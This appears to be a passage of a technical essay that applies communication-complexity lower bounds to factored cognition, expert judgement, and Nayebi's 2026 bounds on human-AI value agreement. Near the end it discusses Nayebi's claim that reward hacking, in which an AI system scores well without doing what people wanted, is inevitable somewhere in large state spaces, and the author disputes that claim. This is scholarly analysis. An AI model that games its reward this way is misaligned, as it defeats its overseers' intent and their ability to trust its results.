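If their inputs are random coin flips, Alice and Bob can answer "not equal" and "conflict" without communicating, since both answers are almost always right. Disjointness stays fairly easy even when the answer is uncertain, as long as the marks are independent. For example, if Alice and Bob each mark 1% of 10,000 terms at random, there is no conflict 37% of the time. Each has only about 100 marks, so Håstad and Wigderson's protocol can find the answer with about 300 bits.

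The hard distribution for disjointness has many marks but at most one conflict. Real contracts may be fairly similar, because careful drafters remove the conflicts they see and may miss one. So we can't assume that hard inputs are rare just because random inputs are easy.

Inner product remains hard on much smaller collections of inputs. Suppose Alice's list comes from some set of 2^6,000 of the 2^10,000 possible lists, and Bob's from a set of the same size. By Lindsey's lemma, being right 51% of the time on inputs chosen at random from these sets still takes at least 1,989 bits. With 2^5,000 lists each, the lemma gives no bound, and no bound can hold for all such sets, because the answer is always 0 if Alice can mark only the first 5,000 terms and Bob only the last 5,000.

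When computing parity, a combiner who can predict the fragments may not need the reports. If each of 1,000 fragments independently has a 0.01% chance of odd parity, a combiner who always answers "even" without reading anything is right 91% of the time.

### Shared knowledge and limited time

Shared background knowledge also shortens messages. Suppose Bob knows a template of 10,000 yes-or-no clauses, and each clause in Alice's text differs from the template with probability 1%. Alice can then send her whole text in about 808 bits on average. Copies of one person share far more than a template, so a brief remark between them may convey a great deal.

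This doesn't contradict the bounds, because the protocol can include anything both parties know, and the counting rule covers only the fragments still possible. But it is risky, because if two copies share the false belief that a program runs the same on every computer, neither will mention it, and the short message will mislead them both.

Limits on computation mean that real workers may need more than the minimum number of bits, because the best protocol may use a code that no person could decode in ten minutes. Sending more bits may not help, since a worker can have all the necessary information and still get the answer wrong, as some of the language-model teams did.

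### A function nobody has written down

To apply any of these theorems to expert judgement, we need to know which function the expert computes, and nobody has written that function down. A researcher could still test the counting rule on a small scale by preparing 16 versions of the first half of a contract. For each of the 120 pairs, the researcher would look for a second half that leads the expert to a different verdict on each version. If every pair has one, a single message about the first half needs at least four bits. Establishing a minimum of 1,000 bits this way would take 2^1,000 versions, which is too many to prepare.

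A better approach is to find a problem with a known lower bound inside the judgement. Suppose that, within some family of contracts, an expert rejects exactly those that both require and forbid the same term. If the family allows any subset of 10,000 terms to be required and any subset to be forbidden, the expert's judgement includes disjointness. Two workers, one holding the required terms and the other the forbidden terms, then need to exchange at least 10,000 bits to reproduce it without errors. This bound holds even if the expert considers many other things when judging contracts outside the family. But an expert who overlooks some conflicts computes a different function, which may need less communication.

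Critics of factored cognition often mention a lawyer and a business owner who draft a contract together. The owner knows the business but not which facts matter legally, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. These critics expect an owner who is also a lawyer to write a better contract. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million situations, so the pair may not be limited by the number of bits they can exchange. If neither of them thinks to ask about an unusual fact, it won't come up even if they can send longer messages.

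### Nayebi's bounds on agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) applies communication complexity to people and AI systems that must agree about values. The model has N agents and M objectives. For each objective, the world is in one of D possible states, and a function gives each state a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different information and possibly different beliefs about which states are likely. For every objective, any two agents must end up with expected scores within ε of each other, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

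The agents are ideal Bayesian reasoners with unlimited computing power, and their messages always arrive intact. Each also knows which states every other agent could tell apart, though not what that agent has observed. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for them, it can only be harder for real people and machines.

The general theorem states that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits. With ten objectives (M), five agents (N) and ε = 0.01, that expression is about 1,700, before multiplying by an unspecified constant factor. With a million objectives it is about 170 million, or 21 megabytes. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but the bound grows only in proportion to M, so the conclusion also requires assuming that the number of objectives is exponentially large.

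Two stronger bounds apply to restricted protocols:

- If the agents' final beliefs must be sufficiently close compared with how far apart they began, log(1/ε) becomes ν + log(1/ε), where ν measures the initial distance between their beliefs. Since ν is at most 1, this at most doubles the expression when ε is one half or less.
- If each bit can change the likelihood of a message by only a constant factor, and the agents reconcile their beliefs by one particular method, the expression becomes M·N²·(Dν + log(1/ε)). A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so this can be large. Naming one of those states takes only 20 bits, however, so the factor D seems to come from reconciling beliefs about all the states by that method.

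Nayebi also gives a protocol that always reaches agreement, using on the order of M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The first term is the number of messages needed to reach a common set of starting beliefs. The number needed after that doesn't depend on the number of states, a result that builds on work by Aaronson from 2005. The same guarantee holds when each message can take only three values, such as "high", "medium" and "low".

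For agents with limited computing power, the proven upper bound on running time is exponential in D. In one example, where two agents share their starting beliefs and accept a very loose agreement, the bound is a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits. It applies to one protocol that makes the agents look almost like ideal reasoners, so it doesn't show that agreement takes that long.

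Another lower bound applies when agents learn each other's beliefs by sampling. If those beliefs differ only about a state with probability around e^(−D), the agents need on the order of e^D samples to find the difference. Nayebi gives this as a reason why reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large set of states. But scores lie between 0 and 1, so before anyone learns which state holds, such a state changes an expected score by at most about e^(−D). The state matters for agreement only if the agents later learn something that makes it likely, or if the objective gives rare events special weight. Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values and concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety.

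The argument that real agents can only do worse also applies only if they face the same problem as the ideal agents. The theorems combine ideal agents with the hardest objectives and starting beliefs, and people's actual disagreements may be much easier to settle. The agents also start with a numerical score for every state, which nobody has for expert judgement. They can satisfy the agreement condition even if they all estimate that score wrongly.
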